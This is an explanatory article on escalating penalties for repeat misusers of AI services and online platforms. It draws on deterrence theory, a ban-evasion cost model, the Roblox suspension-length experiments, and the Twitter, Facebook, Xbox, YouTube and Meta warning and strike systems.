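# Graduated sanctions against repeat misusers of AI systems

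## What graduated sanctions are meant to do

Graduated sanctions are penalties that become heavier as a person's violations accumulate. Courts, regulators, and villages that share a pasture or an irrigation canal have long used them. Online services adopted them too, usually starting with a warning and moving through strikes and a temporary suspension to a ban. Companies that offer AI models now apply versions of this system to people who misuse them. Whether it reduces repeat offending is an empirical question. It is harder to determine whether it can work on someone who spreads misuse over many conversations or accounts, because a service can only increase the penalty if it knows it is dealing with the same person.

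A hypothetical user asks an AI chatbot for a string of abusive messages to send to a former colleague. The chatbot refuses, and the company emails the user a warning that names its rule against harassment. Two weeks later the user tries again with a different story and gets some of the messages. A reviewer finds the conversation, and the company records a strike. After the next attempt, the company records a second strike and suspends the user for a week. When the user tries once more, the company permanently closes the account.

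An account is a user's identity on a service, with a login and a history. A session is one conversation or run of requests, which the service may or may not link to earlier ones. A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty and may expire. A suspension temporarily removes access to an account or some of its features, and a ban removes access with no end date.

These steps act on different things. The chatbot's refusal affects only one session. The warning addresses the person who reads it but doesn't restrict the account. A strike is added to the account's record, while a suspension or ban changes its access. None of these steps carries over to the person's other accounts unless the service has account linkage, meaning an ability to tell that several accounts belong to one person or group. Without it, the banned user in the example can come back under another login,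 which is called ban evasion, and start again with a clean record.

### Four ways a penalty can reduce misuse

The simplest effect of a sanction is to teach the rule. Some people break a rule because they don't know it or have misjudged what it forbids, and a notice identifying the rule may be all they need. People who already knew the rule learn nothing from the notice.

Deterrence occurs when people commit fewer violations because they want to avoid a penalty. *Deterrence*, a chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin on criminal justice policy, separates the effect of the threat of punishment on everybody from the effect of actual punishment on the person punished. A suspension is supposed to have the second effect. Nagin and two co-authors reviewed the evidence from prisons and concluded that, compared with sanctions outside prison, imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly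 increases it. A week's suspension from a chatbot is much milder than a prison term, but the finding is a reason not to assume that experiencing a penalty deters people from repeating a violation.

Incapacitation reduces violations by stopping people from using the service, regardless of what they want or fear. Prison incapacitates people by physically isolating them, but a ban does so only to the extent that they cannot regain access to the service.

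The early steps also let a service gather evidence. Automated detectors make mistakes, and one flagged conversation may come from a novelist or a nurse. Several flags on one account make an innocent explanation less likely, unless the same innocent habit triggered them all. A service that waits for the second or third strike before a ban wrongly bans fewer people, but it also gives real misusers one or two more attempts.

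These effects are hard for an outside observer to tell apart. The usual measure is the reoffence rate, the share of sanctioned users whom the service catches breaking the rules again within a stated period. That rate falls when people learn the rule, fear further sanctions or lose access. It also falls when they continue the misuse from an account that the service has not linked to the old one.

### Why start low and climb

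The standard economic account of punishment does not, on its own, recommend a ladder. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary choice: a person commits it if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. If p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, Y the income from the offence and U the person's utility function, the expected utility is

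p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either p or f lowers this sum. For a person indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters as well as a 50% chance of losing $200. But catching people costs money. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, society would therefore lose least by pushing the probability close to zero and making the punishment high enough to compensate. Such rare and drastic penalties are very different from a policy that starts with a friendly warning.

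Regulators are often reluctant to use drastic penalties. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments regulate business, gives the example of an agency whose only effective power is to withdraw a television station's licence. Taking a station off the air is so severe that the agency can do it only for extraordinary offences. The stations know this, so the threat does little to deter lesser ones. The book proposes an enforcement pyramid instead. Regulators handle most cases at the base, through persuasion. A firm that does not respond gets a warning letter, then civil fines, then criminal prosecution, then a shutdown or a suspended licence, and finally a permanent revocation. If the firm returns to compliance, the regulator treats it more gently again. Regulators can also escalate by inspecting a firm more often, which raises the chance of detecting further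 offences. An AI service can similarly watch an account more closely after a strike.

Their other argument concerns motives. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing managers and following inspectors in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and had met many people who took costly steps to comply even when they faced almost no legal risk for not complying. Starting with punishment insults such people and uses up their goodwill, while never punishing encourages others to cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience of wartime price control in the United States, that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would obey as long as the threat against the 5% was credible. These are one official's impressions, and no one has shown that chatbot users divide in the same way. Still, they illustrate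 how the pyramid is meant to work, with lower levels that suit the large majority and a top that exists mainly to show that majority that severe punishment is possible.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar view in *Governing the Commons* (1990), using case studies of communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had managed shared meadows, forests and irrigation systems over long periods. Graduated sanctions were among the features these communities shared, and the first penalties were surprisingly low. Ostrom's explanation is that most people in such a community will keep the rules as long as they believe that the others do. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures anyone who is basically willing to comply that somebody notices cheating. A heavy fine on a villager who took water in a bad month may cause resentment and reduce later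 compliance. Penalties climb for repeat offenders, in some places as far as banishment.

These villages always combined graduated sanctions with other arrangements, especially users watching one another, so the effect of gradation alone cannot be determined from these cases. The cases also include exceptions to gradation. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, a single farmer who broke a dike could gain so much and do so much harm that all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over. Ostrom held that when one violation is that damaging, a community needs full compliance and cannot rely on gentle reminders.

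The case against relying on severity is now mostly empirical. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, found consistent evidence that a greater police presence deters crime, and at most a modest effect from lengthening prison sentences that are already long. Nagin's later chapter argues that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Part of the reason may be that an arrest brings shame and lost standing, whatever the court decides later.

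Several of the studies behind this conclusion are relevant to graduated sanctions. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence. The threat therefore did deter crime, though the cost of the imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Florida, Lee and McCrary looked for a drop in offending at age 18, when adult courts and their heavier sentences take over, and found almost none. By contrast, a randomized trial on unpaid court fines found that an imminent threat of even a short time in jail got people to pay. Nagin interprets the results together as evidence of diminishing returns, where the first increments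 of punishment matter if they are likely to be imposed, and later increments add little. For an online service, this would make a small penalty applied quickly and reliably more useful than a severe one that is seldom applied.

### What a ban costs the person banned

Online services are at a disadvantage compared with criminal courts because a user can serve a sanction under one name and carry on under another. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

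Let L be the value of access to the user, c the cost of a new account, and q the chance that the service recognizes the new account and closes it too. A banned user can stay away and lose L. Or the user can return, which costs c for certain and, with probability q, the loss of L after all. A calculating user takes whichever is cheaper, so the ban really costs

B = min(L, c + qL).

If p is the chance that the service catches the misuse, the ban deters when p × B exceeds the gain from misuse.

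Suppose access is worth $500, a new account costs $5, and the service catches half of all misuse. If the service recognizes one in ten returning users, then B is $5 + $50 = $55 and the expected penalty is $27.50. If it recognizes nine in ten, B is $5 + $450 = $455 and the expected penalty is $227.50, close to the $250 it would be if banned users could never return. Someone who expects to gain $100 from misuse would be deterred only in the second case.

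Changing the other quantities has less effect. If recognition stayed at one in ten, catching every violation would raise the expected penalty only to $55. Doubling the value of access would raise it to $52.50, and making new accounts ten times as expensive would raise it to $50. The service can't use Becker's recipe of a low probability and a huge punishment, because it has no punishment larger than B. And for an actor who runs Sybil accounts (many accounts that pose as different users), losing any one of them is a running cost.

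The formula overstates the expected penalty because it allows the user only one attempt to return. If a user can keep trying, and every new account has the same independent chance of being recognized, the expected cost of getting back in is c / (1 − q). At q = 0.9, that cost is $50, and the expected penalty drops from $227.50 to $25. Recognition is probably not independent, since a service that has identified a returning person once is better placed to do it again. But the gap between the two penalties suggests that even a fairly high recognition rate may protect less than it seems to.

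*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves the same point about reputation. In its model, players meet at random in each period and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each; a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1; two cheats get nothing. In every period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. If names are permanent, the threat of being cheated in the next round is enough to make almost everybody cooperate. If new names are free, a cheat can escape that punishment by taking a new name and passing for a newcomer.

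Players can still sustain cooperation if established members exploit newcomers for a while, so that a new name is worth less than an old one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues. It lowers the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1). They proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better. The average loss is small, but it falls on every honest newcomer, because nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. Online services impose similar dues when they restrict new accounts until they have built up a history.

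They considered two solutions, which correspond to the c and the q above. The first is an entry fee that makes new names expensive, but it fails when people differ in wealth. A fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating and paying again will keep poorer people out altogether, and a lower one deters only the poor. The second is a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier". A trusted intermediary checks who each person is and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given community, using encryption that keeps it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. People could remain anonymous but could not shed a bad record. The scheme restores nearly full cooperation in the model, but it needs somebody who can verify identities reliably.

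### Where an AI service differs from a social platform

Abuse on a social platform usually has an audience, so both the target of an insult and anyone who reads the thread can report it. Similarly, in the irrigation systems that Ostrom described, the farmer next in line for water waits at the canal and sees at once if the farmer before him runs over time. Monitoring there takes almost no effort because the people with the strongest interest in catching a violation are already present. A conversation with an AI model has no comparable observer. If the model produces a fraudulent email, the recipient may report the email but cannot see the session in which the model wrote it. The chance of detection, which matters more than the severity of punishment in Nagin's evidence, therefore depends almost entirely on the company's own monitoring and on whether that monitoring connects one session with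 the next.

The other difference is that a misuser may need only one successful answer. Escalating penalties have time to influence a harasser or spammer, who has to keep coming back to the platform, but not someone who wants a single piece of dangerous technical help. Ayres and Braithwaite recognized this problem in their own scheme. They wrote that trying persuasion first fails when a determined profit-seeker meets the regulator only once, as with a customs offender in a foreign country, and that the law needs penalties that incapacitate irrational offenders.

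Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the service bans a user only at the third violation it detects, and that it detects each violation with a probability of one half. A user who plans three violations then has a one-in-eight chance of being banned. Even if the service recognizes nine in ten returning users, the expected penalty is about $57 instead of $227.50, and it arrives after the third violation. A user who needs only one answer risks just a warning, so the protection has to come from the model's refusal, or from a service that skips the lower steps when the request is dangerous enough.

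## Roblox: two experiments on the length of suspensions

A service that escalates from warnings to bans has to decide how long each suspension should last, with little evidence to guide it. Some of the best evidence comes from Roblox, an online platform where people play user-made games and talk by text and voice. In summer 2024, when Roblox had about 80 million daily users, its researchers randomly assigned longer or shorter suspensions to about 774,000 users who had broken the rules. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025), in *In Suspense About Suspensions?*, reported that fewer people reoffended after the longer suspensions, though the difference was small and shrank within weeks.

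### How the experiments worked

Experiment 1 covered 511,304 users who had just committed their first violation in a month. Each had an even chance of a one-hour or a one-day suspension. The researchers chose an hour because, like a time-out, it interrupts play but lets the user return the same day. Experiment 2 compared one-day and three-day suspensions among 262,745 other users who had committed their second violation in a month.

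Roblox had already penalized most of the users in these experiments, so a "first violation in a month" was usually not a user's first ever. Only 28% of the users in Experiment 1 had a clean record before it, and about 41% had at least five earlier violations. In Experiment 2, about 72% had at least five.

The violations included harassment, bullying and scamming, according to *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, Northeastern University's article about the research. Every case started with a report from another user, which automatic classifiers and human moderators then reviewed. The researchers excluded children under 13 and the most serious violations.

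Many Roblox users have several accounts, so the researchers used Roblox's account linkage to group accounts that seemed to belong to one person and assigned each group one suspension length. Randomizing by individual account could have given the same person an hour on one account and a day on another. A violation on any account in a group counted as a reoffence.

The researchers measured violations from the start of the suspension because someone suspended on one account could still play on another, and measuring from the end would have missed any violations in between. But the measured period then includes time when one group was still locked out of an account and the other was not, so some of the difference between the groups could be due to incapacitation.

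The experiments ran for 26 days, from July 19 to August 14, 2024. Users entered when they received a suspension and stayed under observation until the end, so someone who entered in the last week had only a few days to reoffend. To reduce noise, the researchers adjusted each result for the user's behaviour in the week before.

### Fewer people reoffended

In Experiment 1, 27.0% of users reoffended after a one-hour suspension and 25.2% after a one-day suspension, a relative fall of 6.7%, or about 1.8 percentage points. In Experiment 2, 47.2% reoffended after a one-day suspension and 43.4% after a three-day suspension, a relative fall of 8.1%, or about 3.8 points. Roblox had to give the longer suspension to about 55 users in Experiment 1, and about 26 in Experiment 2, to have one fewer reoffender.

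| Share of users who reoffended | Experiment 1, one hour | Experiment 1, one day | Experiment 2, one day | Experiment 2, three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of the experiment | 27.0% | 25.2% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Within 7 days | 20.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 14 days | 30.8% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Within 21 days | 38.6% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 60.1% |

The 21-day rates are higher than the overall ones because they include only users whom the researchers could observe for at least 21 days. They are a better measure of how common reoffending was. Within three weeks of a second violation, about six in ten users had committed another, whichever suspension they got.

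Preventing one reoffender took about the same amount of additional suspension in both experiments, roughly 53 days in total. That was spread over 55 users with 23 extra hours each in Experiment 1, and 26 users with 48 extra hours each in Experiment 2. These figures show no sign of the diminishing returns that Nagin described, but the two groups of users were so different that this is hardly a test.

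Other measures of misconduct moved less consistently. In Experiment 1, penalties per user fell by 6.4% and reports from other users by 4.6%. In Experiment 2, penalties per user fell by 3.4%, and the 1.7% drop in reports could easily be chance. The number of reoffenders in Experiment 2 fell by 8.1%, more than penalties did, so those who did reoffend received slightly more penalties each under the longer suspension (about 3.6, against 3.4). The three-day suspension may have mostly stopped people who would have reoffended once or twice, and had little effect on the worst offenders.

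### First-time and frequent violators

Gleason and colleagues also grouped users by their number of violations since joining Roblox. They concluded that longer suspensions work best on first-time violators, which is true in relative terms. In Experiment 1, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among users with no earlier violations, 9.0% among those with one to four, and 4.4% among those with five or more.

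In percentage points, a day's suspension reduced reoffending about equally in both groups. The reoffence rate fell 1.6 points among first-time violators, from 12.8% to 11.2%, and 1.8 points among frequent violators, from 41.5% to 39.7%. The relative effect on frequent violators looks weak because so many of them reoffended anyway.

To find where longer suspensions prevent the most reoffending, a platform should compare percentage-point reductions, and by that measure Experiment 1 gives no reason to reserve them for first-time violators. Experiment 2 excluded first-time violators by design. In it, people with one to four earlier violations responded somewhat more than frequent violators, in both percentage-point and relative terms. Their reoffense rate fell from 31.5% to 27.1%, while that of frequent violators fell from 53.2% to 49.6%.

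The relative figures do matter for judging whether the penalty changes what a typical member of the group does. It rarely did for frequent violators, about four in ten of whom reoffended before Experiment 1 ended, whichever suspension they received.

### Playing on through a suspension

During the hours when the one-hour suspension was over and the one-day suspension was still running, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 33%. In Experiment 2, the corresponding figure for a three-day suspension compared with a one-day suspension was 26%. Both reductions would have been 100% if nobody could get around a suspension. The researchers concluded that users were probably switching to other accounts. A backlog could also have contributed if moderators sometimes dealt with older reports after a suspension had begun, but it would have to be large to explain a gap of this size.

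The 26% probably slightly understates the effect of the lock-out, because it is based on all reoffending since the start of the suspension. That includes the first day, when both groups in Experiment 2 were suspended and could only commit violations from other accounts.

The figures on playing time fit the same explanation. There are only 624 hours in 26 days, so if every user had played on one account at a time, the standard deviation of playing time could not have been above 312 hours. In the one-day group of Experiment 2, it was 8,065 hours. Some of these "users" were therefore probably large clusters of accounts running at once, belonging either to one person or to several people whom Roblox had wrongly treated as one.

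Longer suspensions also had little effect on how much people played. In Experiment 1, neither the number of active days nor the total time changed significantly. In Experiment 2, active days fell by 1.7%, from 12.4 to 12.2, and total time did not change significantly. Gleason and colleagues regard this as good news for platforms, which may hesitate to impose longer suspensions for fear of losing business. But these users were active on at least 12 of 26 days, so if they had really been unable to play for two more days, their active days should have fallen by about one, not 0.2. Some may have made up for it by playing more after the suspension, but the obvious explanation is that many kept playing while suspended.

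First-time violators' total time on Roblox fell by 5.1% in Experiment 1, while that of frequent violators hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that first-time violators are more likely to have only one account. Because they spent less time on Roblox, they also had fewer chances to break a rule, which may explain part of the fall in their reoffending.

This matters for graduated sanctions because Roblox had already linked the accounts in question, which is the only reason the researchers could count violations on a second account. Yet the suspension applied to only one account. The experiments therefore measured suspensions that people could avoid by using another account, even one that Roblox had linked to them. Roblox's *Introducing the Ban API and Alt Account Detection*, a notice to game developers on the platform, offered a tool that also bans a person's suspected other accounts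 from a game. Roblox called the tool a first step towards suspending such accounts on the platform itself. A suspension that covered every linked account might work considerably better, or it might push people to open accounts that Roblox couldn't link.

Unlinked accounts are also a problem for the main result. In the same notice, Roblox wrote that it had tuned its linkage to avoid false matches and that some alternate accounts might go undetected. A longer suspension gives people more reason to use one of those accounts, so the researchers probably missed more violations in the longer-suspension group, which would make the longer suspension look more effective than it was. If the share of people who reoffended only on an unlinked account was just 1.8 points higher in the one-day group than in the one-hour group, that difference would account for the whole effect in Experiment 1.

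### Delay or reform

The effect was strongest while the longer suspension was in force and faded quickly afterwards. After 14 days, the relative reduction was 5.7% in Experiment 1 and 7.2% in Experiment 2. After 21 days, the reductions were 3.1% and 4.6%.

Some fading is inevitable in a cumulative measure, because a fixed gap becomes a smaller proportion of a growing total, but the gap itself also shrank. It fell from 1.9 points on day 7 to 1.2 on day 21 in Experiment 1, and from 4.7 to 2.9 in Experiment 2, a loss of a little over a third in each. If everyone who behaved well in the first week had reformed for good, the gap would have stayed the same or grown.

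The rates in the table give a rough idea of when the longer suspension stopped working. In Experiment 1, 79.5% of the one-hour group had not reoffended by day 7. Between then and day 21, 18.1% of the group reoffended for the first time, which is about 23% of those who had not reoffended in the first week. The share was also about 23% in the one-day group, and about 40% in both groups in Experiment 2. So after the first week, people who had served the longer suspension reoffended at about the same rate as the others.

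This calculation is approximate, because the day 7 and day 21 rates come from overlapping but different sets of users. It could also miss a small lasting effect, since the longer suspension leaves more people in the "still clean" group who would otherwise have reoffended already. Still, it suggests that the benefit arose almost entirely in the first week, from incapacitation (the lock-out itself) and perhaps short-lived deterrence (a few days of caution after it), with little sign of reform.

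The longer suspensions added 23 hours in Experiment 1 and 48 hours in Experiment 2, but among people who reoffended, they delayed the next violation by an average of only 10.6 and 12 hours. These averages leave out everyone who did not reoffend, so they don't give the delay for a typical user. Still, they are hard to reconcile with people waiting out the full suspension and then resuming their earlier behavior.

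### What the comparison leaves open

Every user in these experiments received a suspension, so the results show the effect of making a suspension longer but not the effect of suspending someone in the first place. The one-hour group comes closest to an unpunished group. A suspension started when moderators imposed it, whether or not the user was online, so some one-hour suspensions must have run out before the user noticed. Those users still had to acknowledge a notice before using their accounts again, which makes their penalty similar to a warning.

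The experiments also did not test a full series of rising penalties against a series of equal ones, and different people took part in each experiment. Experiment 2 suggests that three days is better than one for a second violation, but it does not show whether a milder first penalty makes the second more or less effective. Because users did not know in advance which suspension they would get, the experiments also did not measure any deterrent effect that a published scale of penalties might have on people who have not yet broken a rule.

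Friends comparing penalties could have affected the results, because a one-day suspension might seem unfair to someone whose friend got an hour. The researchers tested whether people suspended for a day reoffended more when more of their friends had received one-hour suspensions, and found no strong evidence that they did.

If Roblox missed the same proportion of violations in both groups, the relative effect would be about right, but the true proportion of people kept from reoffending would be higher than one in 55 or one in 26. If the longer suspension made people more careful about who might report them, some of the apparent improvement would come from people hiding their violations better.

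Leavitt and Daly worked for Roblox, and Gleason was employed there during the study while a doctoral student at Northeastern, so they also had a stake in the subject. Nobody outside the company could have run such an experiment, and random assignment at this scale leaves little room for bias in the basic comparison. Bias could more easily affect the interpretation, especially the reassuring claim that longer suspensions hardly reduce engagement, because that claim depends so much on people having other accounts.

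### Other evidence on length

Before Roblox, the main online study of suspension length was observational. In *Effects of suspensions on offences and damage of suspended offenders*, Yokotani and Takano (2022) analysed six months of data from Pigg Party, a Japanese chat platform with avatars, covering 263,491 users, 182,227 offences and 12,780 suspensions. The suspensions were either permanent or lasted 24 or 48 hours. Yokotani and Takano compared what happened after each suspension with a simulated version of the network, and found that all three kinds reduced later offending by the suspended users and their peers. Gleason and colleagues point out that Yokotani and Takano reported no notable difference between one day and two.

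Pigg Party issued only about one suspension for every 14 offences, so its moderators were choosing whom to suspend, and the comparison relies on the simulation to correct for that. The study found that suspending people is better than not suspending them, which the Roblox experiments could not test, but this finding depends on the simulation being accurate.

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block and found no significant difference in reoffending between blocks of up to a day and longer ones. Editors with longer blocks were more likely to leave, with 30% gone within a month against 24%. The reoffending result may not contradict Roblox's, because Wikipedia's moderators decide how long a block lasts. If they give longer blocks to editors who seem more likely to reoffend, that could cancel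 out a real benefit. The sample was also small, at about 6,000 editors. The margin of error on the difference would be around 2.5 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an effect the size of the one in Roblox's first experiment.

Evidence on suspensions outside the internet is mixed. *Less is More*, a study of New York City schools by the American Institutes for Research, compared similar students who had received different punishments for similar incidents. More severe suspensions did not deter later misbehaviour and may have made it worse among younger students. They also reduced the chance of graduating. By contrast, Gleason and colleagues cite a study of drivers in which licence suspensions of 91 to 180 days were associated with fewer later offences than suspensions of up to 30 days. Losing access to a game for a few days is a much smaller loss than being suspended from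 school or driving, so neither result carries over easily.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Roblox experiments, but the company has continued in the same direction. Its chat time-outs for small but repeated violations used to last at most 30 minutes. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) describes a policy under which they now last from five minutes to several days, depending on the number and severity of the violations. Repeat offenders can still lose their accounts. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that experiments in 2025 with notifications and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. Those effects are about as large as the ones from longer suspensions. Roblox gave no details of the design, and because it tested notifications and time-outs together, the notifications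 may have had as much effect as the time-outs.

Operators can also change what a user must do to get back in. *Turning Punishment into Performance* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a large multiplayer game that had let penalized players regain access by taking part in matches. In one region, the operator began to require good results instead, a rule the researchers call "win-to-unlock". Players under the new rule misbehaved less than similar players elsewhere. The rule gives players a reason to try, where before they could get through the penalty by sabotaging or abandoning matches. It may also have lengthened the penalty for players who kept losing, so the benefit could be partly due to the longer penalty.

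## Twitter, Xbox, YouTube and Meta: warnings and strikes

The Roblox experiments could not show whether a light penalty is better than none, but two studies of other platforms come closer. On Twitter, a warning from a stranger reduced hateful language by about a tenth for a week. On Facebook, deleting a comment and warning its author reduced later rule-breaking by considerably more. Xbox, YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, base their strike systems on the belief that most people stop after the first step. Most people probably do, but the companies' figures don't show that the penalty is the reason.

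### A warning from a stranger on Twitter

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, wanted to warn people who had good reason to believe the warning, so they looked for Twitter users who posted hateful language and followed someone Twitter had just suspended. In July 2020 they downloaded 600,000 recent tweets that contained words from a dictionary of hateful terms. They picked out the 5,754 users who had posted these tweets from accounts opened that year, because they expected Twitter to suspend new accounts more often. They saved the lists of these users' followers so that they could find the followers of any account Twitter later suspended.

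Within two weeks, Twitter had suspended 59 of these users. The researchers dropped those with missing follower lists or too few suitable followers, which left 27. Together, these 27 had 4,327 followers who had used a hateful term in at least 3% of their tweets over a month.

The researchers randomly assigned each follower to receive one of six warnings or none. They sent the warnings as public tweets from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. Every warning began by naming the suspended account and saying that the sender suspected hateful language was the reason, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). One warning then mentioned a temporary suspension, and another the permanent loss of posts, friends and followers. A more polite version told users they had "every right" to express themselves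 before warning that hate speech can lead to suspension.

In the week after the warning, the share of tweets with hateful language among people who got one fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, a relative fall of 10%. The average user tweeted about eight times a day, so the drop was less than half a hateful tweet per person over the week. A month after the warning, the researchers could no longer find an effect.

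The polite wording seemed to work best, with a fall of 15–20%, but this is weak evidence for politeness because the differences between the six versions were small and the results supported none of the researchers' predictions about which would work better. The two warnings that stressed the consequences of a suspension had the least effect, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. That would fit Nagin's view that severity matters less than certainty. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language instead of frightening them, in which case the effect was not really deterrence.

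The study measured words from a dictionary, so a user who switched to other insults would have appeared to improve. Of the 4,327 followers, 1,889 came from one suspended user, so the result depends fairly heavily on that account's audience. An official warning might have carried more weight than a stranger's, or it might have provoked a backlash. The people in the experiment had not received a penalty themselves but learned about somebody else's. Chatbot users would rarely learn of another user's penalty, since they don't follow one another's accounts.

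### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied penalties that Facebook itself imposed, using 412 million comments that 1.3 million adult users in the United States posted in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score passed a first threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. If it passed a second, higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Commenters with another recent violation also could not post for 24 hours.

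A regression discontinuity design can estimate how deleting a Facebook comment affects the person who wrote it. It compares people whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with people whose comments scored just below it. Their comments are almost the same, so if the two groups behave differently afterwards, the deletion is the likely cause. Comparing everyone whose comments were deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threats differ from people who don't.

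Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold, for example after a user report, and left up some above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 40 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.04 per person. The threshold changes whether a comment is deleted for only 40% of people, so a deletion prevents an average of 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 later violations for each of them.

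For people with no recent violation, deleting a comment led to an estimated 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next seven days, a drop of about half from the average of 0.23 among people just below the deletion threshold. The estimated drop for repeat offenders was similar but less precise, at 0.11 over a week, not counting the 24 hours in which they couldn't post. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on either group.

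Violations fell partly because people commented less. In the first week, those with no recent violation wrote 4.6 fewer comments than people just below the threshold, who averaged 13. That drop alone would explain about two-thirds of the fall in violations. Over four weeks, the difference in comments almost disappeared, while the difference in violations grew to 0.19, so people seem to have gone back to commenting as much as before but broken the rule less often. About 60% of the four-week reduction came in the first week, which suggests that the effect weakened but did not reverse.

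In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also led to about 0.9 fewer violations by the other participants, who had received no warning and saw no sign of the deletion. Removing a provocation presumably prevents some of the replies to it. An AI service can't expect this benefit from cutting off a private conversation, which has no other participants.

The warning may account for most of the change in commenters' behaviour, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the deletion itself. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually already hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with no action. Deletion removes the comment completely and comes with a warning, while people whose comments are hidden may never find out.

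The estimates also apply only to comments near the threshold, not to the most blatant threats. The researchers counted violations that Facebook had caught, so they could not tell whether an author had stopped making threats or had learned to phrase them less obviously. Like the Roblox researchers, Cheng worked for the company that ran the platform.

### How three platforms count strikes

On most platforms, a warning is only the lowest level of sanction. The table compares the standard penalties on Xbox, Microsoft's gaming network, with those on YouTube and Facebook.

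| | Xbox | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | One or more strikes, depending on severity | Usually a warning | Usually a strike that brings only a warning |
| Middle steps | Suspension of 1 day at one or two strikes, 3 days at three, 7 at four, 14 at five, 21 at six, 60 at seven | No posting for one week at the first strike and two weeks at the second | Limits on features such as posting in groups at two to six strikes; no posting for 1 day at seven, 3 days at eight, 7 days at nine |
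| Top step | One year at eight strikes | Possible permanent removal at three strikes in 90 days | No posting for 30 days at ten or more strikes; a ban if violations continue |
| Strikes expire after | Six months | 90 days | One year |
| Removal by training | None announced | The warning, but not a strike | The first strike, once in 12 months |

When Xbox introduced its system in 2023, it compared strikes to the demerit points that many countries put on driving licences. TechRaptor, a gaming news site, listed one strike for profanity or cheating and two for sexually inappropriate behaviour. A single violation can therefore move a player up several steps. Suspensions block only social features such as messaging, voice chat and multiplayer games. A suspended player can still play alone and keeps any purchased games.

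YouTube's series of penalties is the shortest of the three. Under its current rules, a creator who gets a warning can take a short course on the policy they broke, and the warning then expires after 90 days unless they break the same policy again in that time. Deleting the offending video does not remove a strike. The one-week freeze for a first strike begins only when the creator acknowledges it, so it can't end before they notice it, as some of Roblox's one-hour suspensions must have.

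YouTube has also softened its harshest sanction, the ban. In October 2025, it began a pilot that lets some banned creators ask for a new channel one year after losing the old one. They start without their old subscribers but may re-upload old videos that comply with the rules. The pilot excludes people banned for copyright infringement or for breaking YouTube's rules on creator responsibility, and reviewers consider how severe or persistent the violations were. In August 2026, YouTube still described the program as a gradual pilot that not every eligible creator could use.

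YouTube is also testing a newer measure that applies before a ban. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations*, reported in October that some channels facing removal for spam now get 30 days to clean up instead. YouTube locks the channel, and the owner can edit or delete the offending videos, delete all of them, or appeal. If the owner does nothing, YouTube removes the channel. Both changes give creators a legitimate way to stay or return, which might make ban evasion less attractive.

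Facebook's current ladder dates from a 2023 reform. Before then, Facebook quickly imposed long penalties such as a 30-day block on posting. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Meta's announcement of the change, Bickert (2023) wrote that these blocks frustrated people who had made honest mistakes and taught them little about the rules. The blocks also made persistent offenders harder to spot, according to Bickert, and sometimes let them stay on the site longer. A blocked user can't post, so they can't collect the further strikes that would lead to a ban. If Meta is right, a long suspension prevents violations while it lasts but can delay the removal of the worst offenders, an effect that the Roblox experiments did not measure.

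Meta's published rules are partly inconsistent. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, updated in November 2024, gives the escalating penalties in the table. Its *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, says that a user may face 30-day restrictions or lose the account after five strikes. A user with six strikes can't tell from these pages whether the next violation will bring a one-day posting restriction or a ban. The strike count is also uncertain, because Meta may count several posts removed together as one strike, according to its *Counting strikes*.

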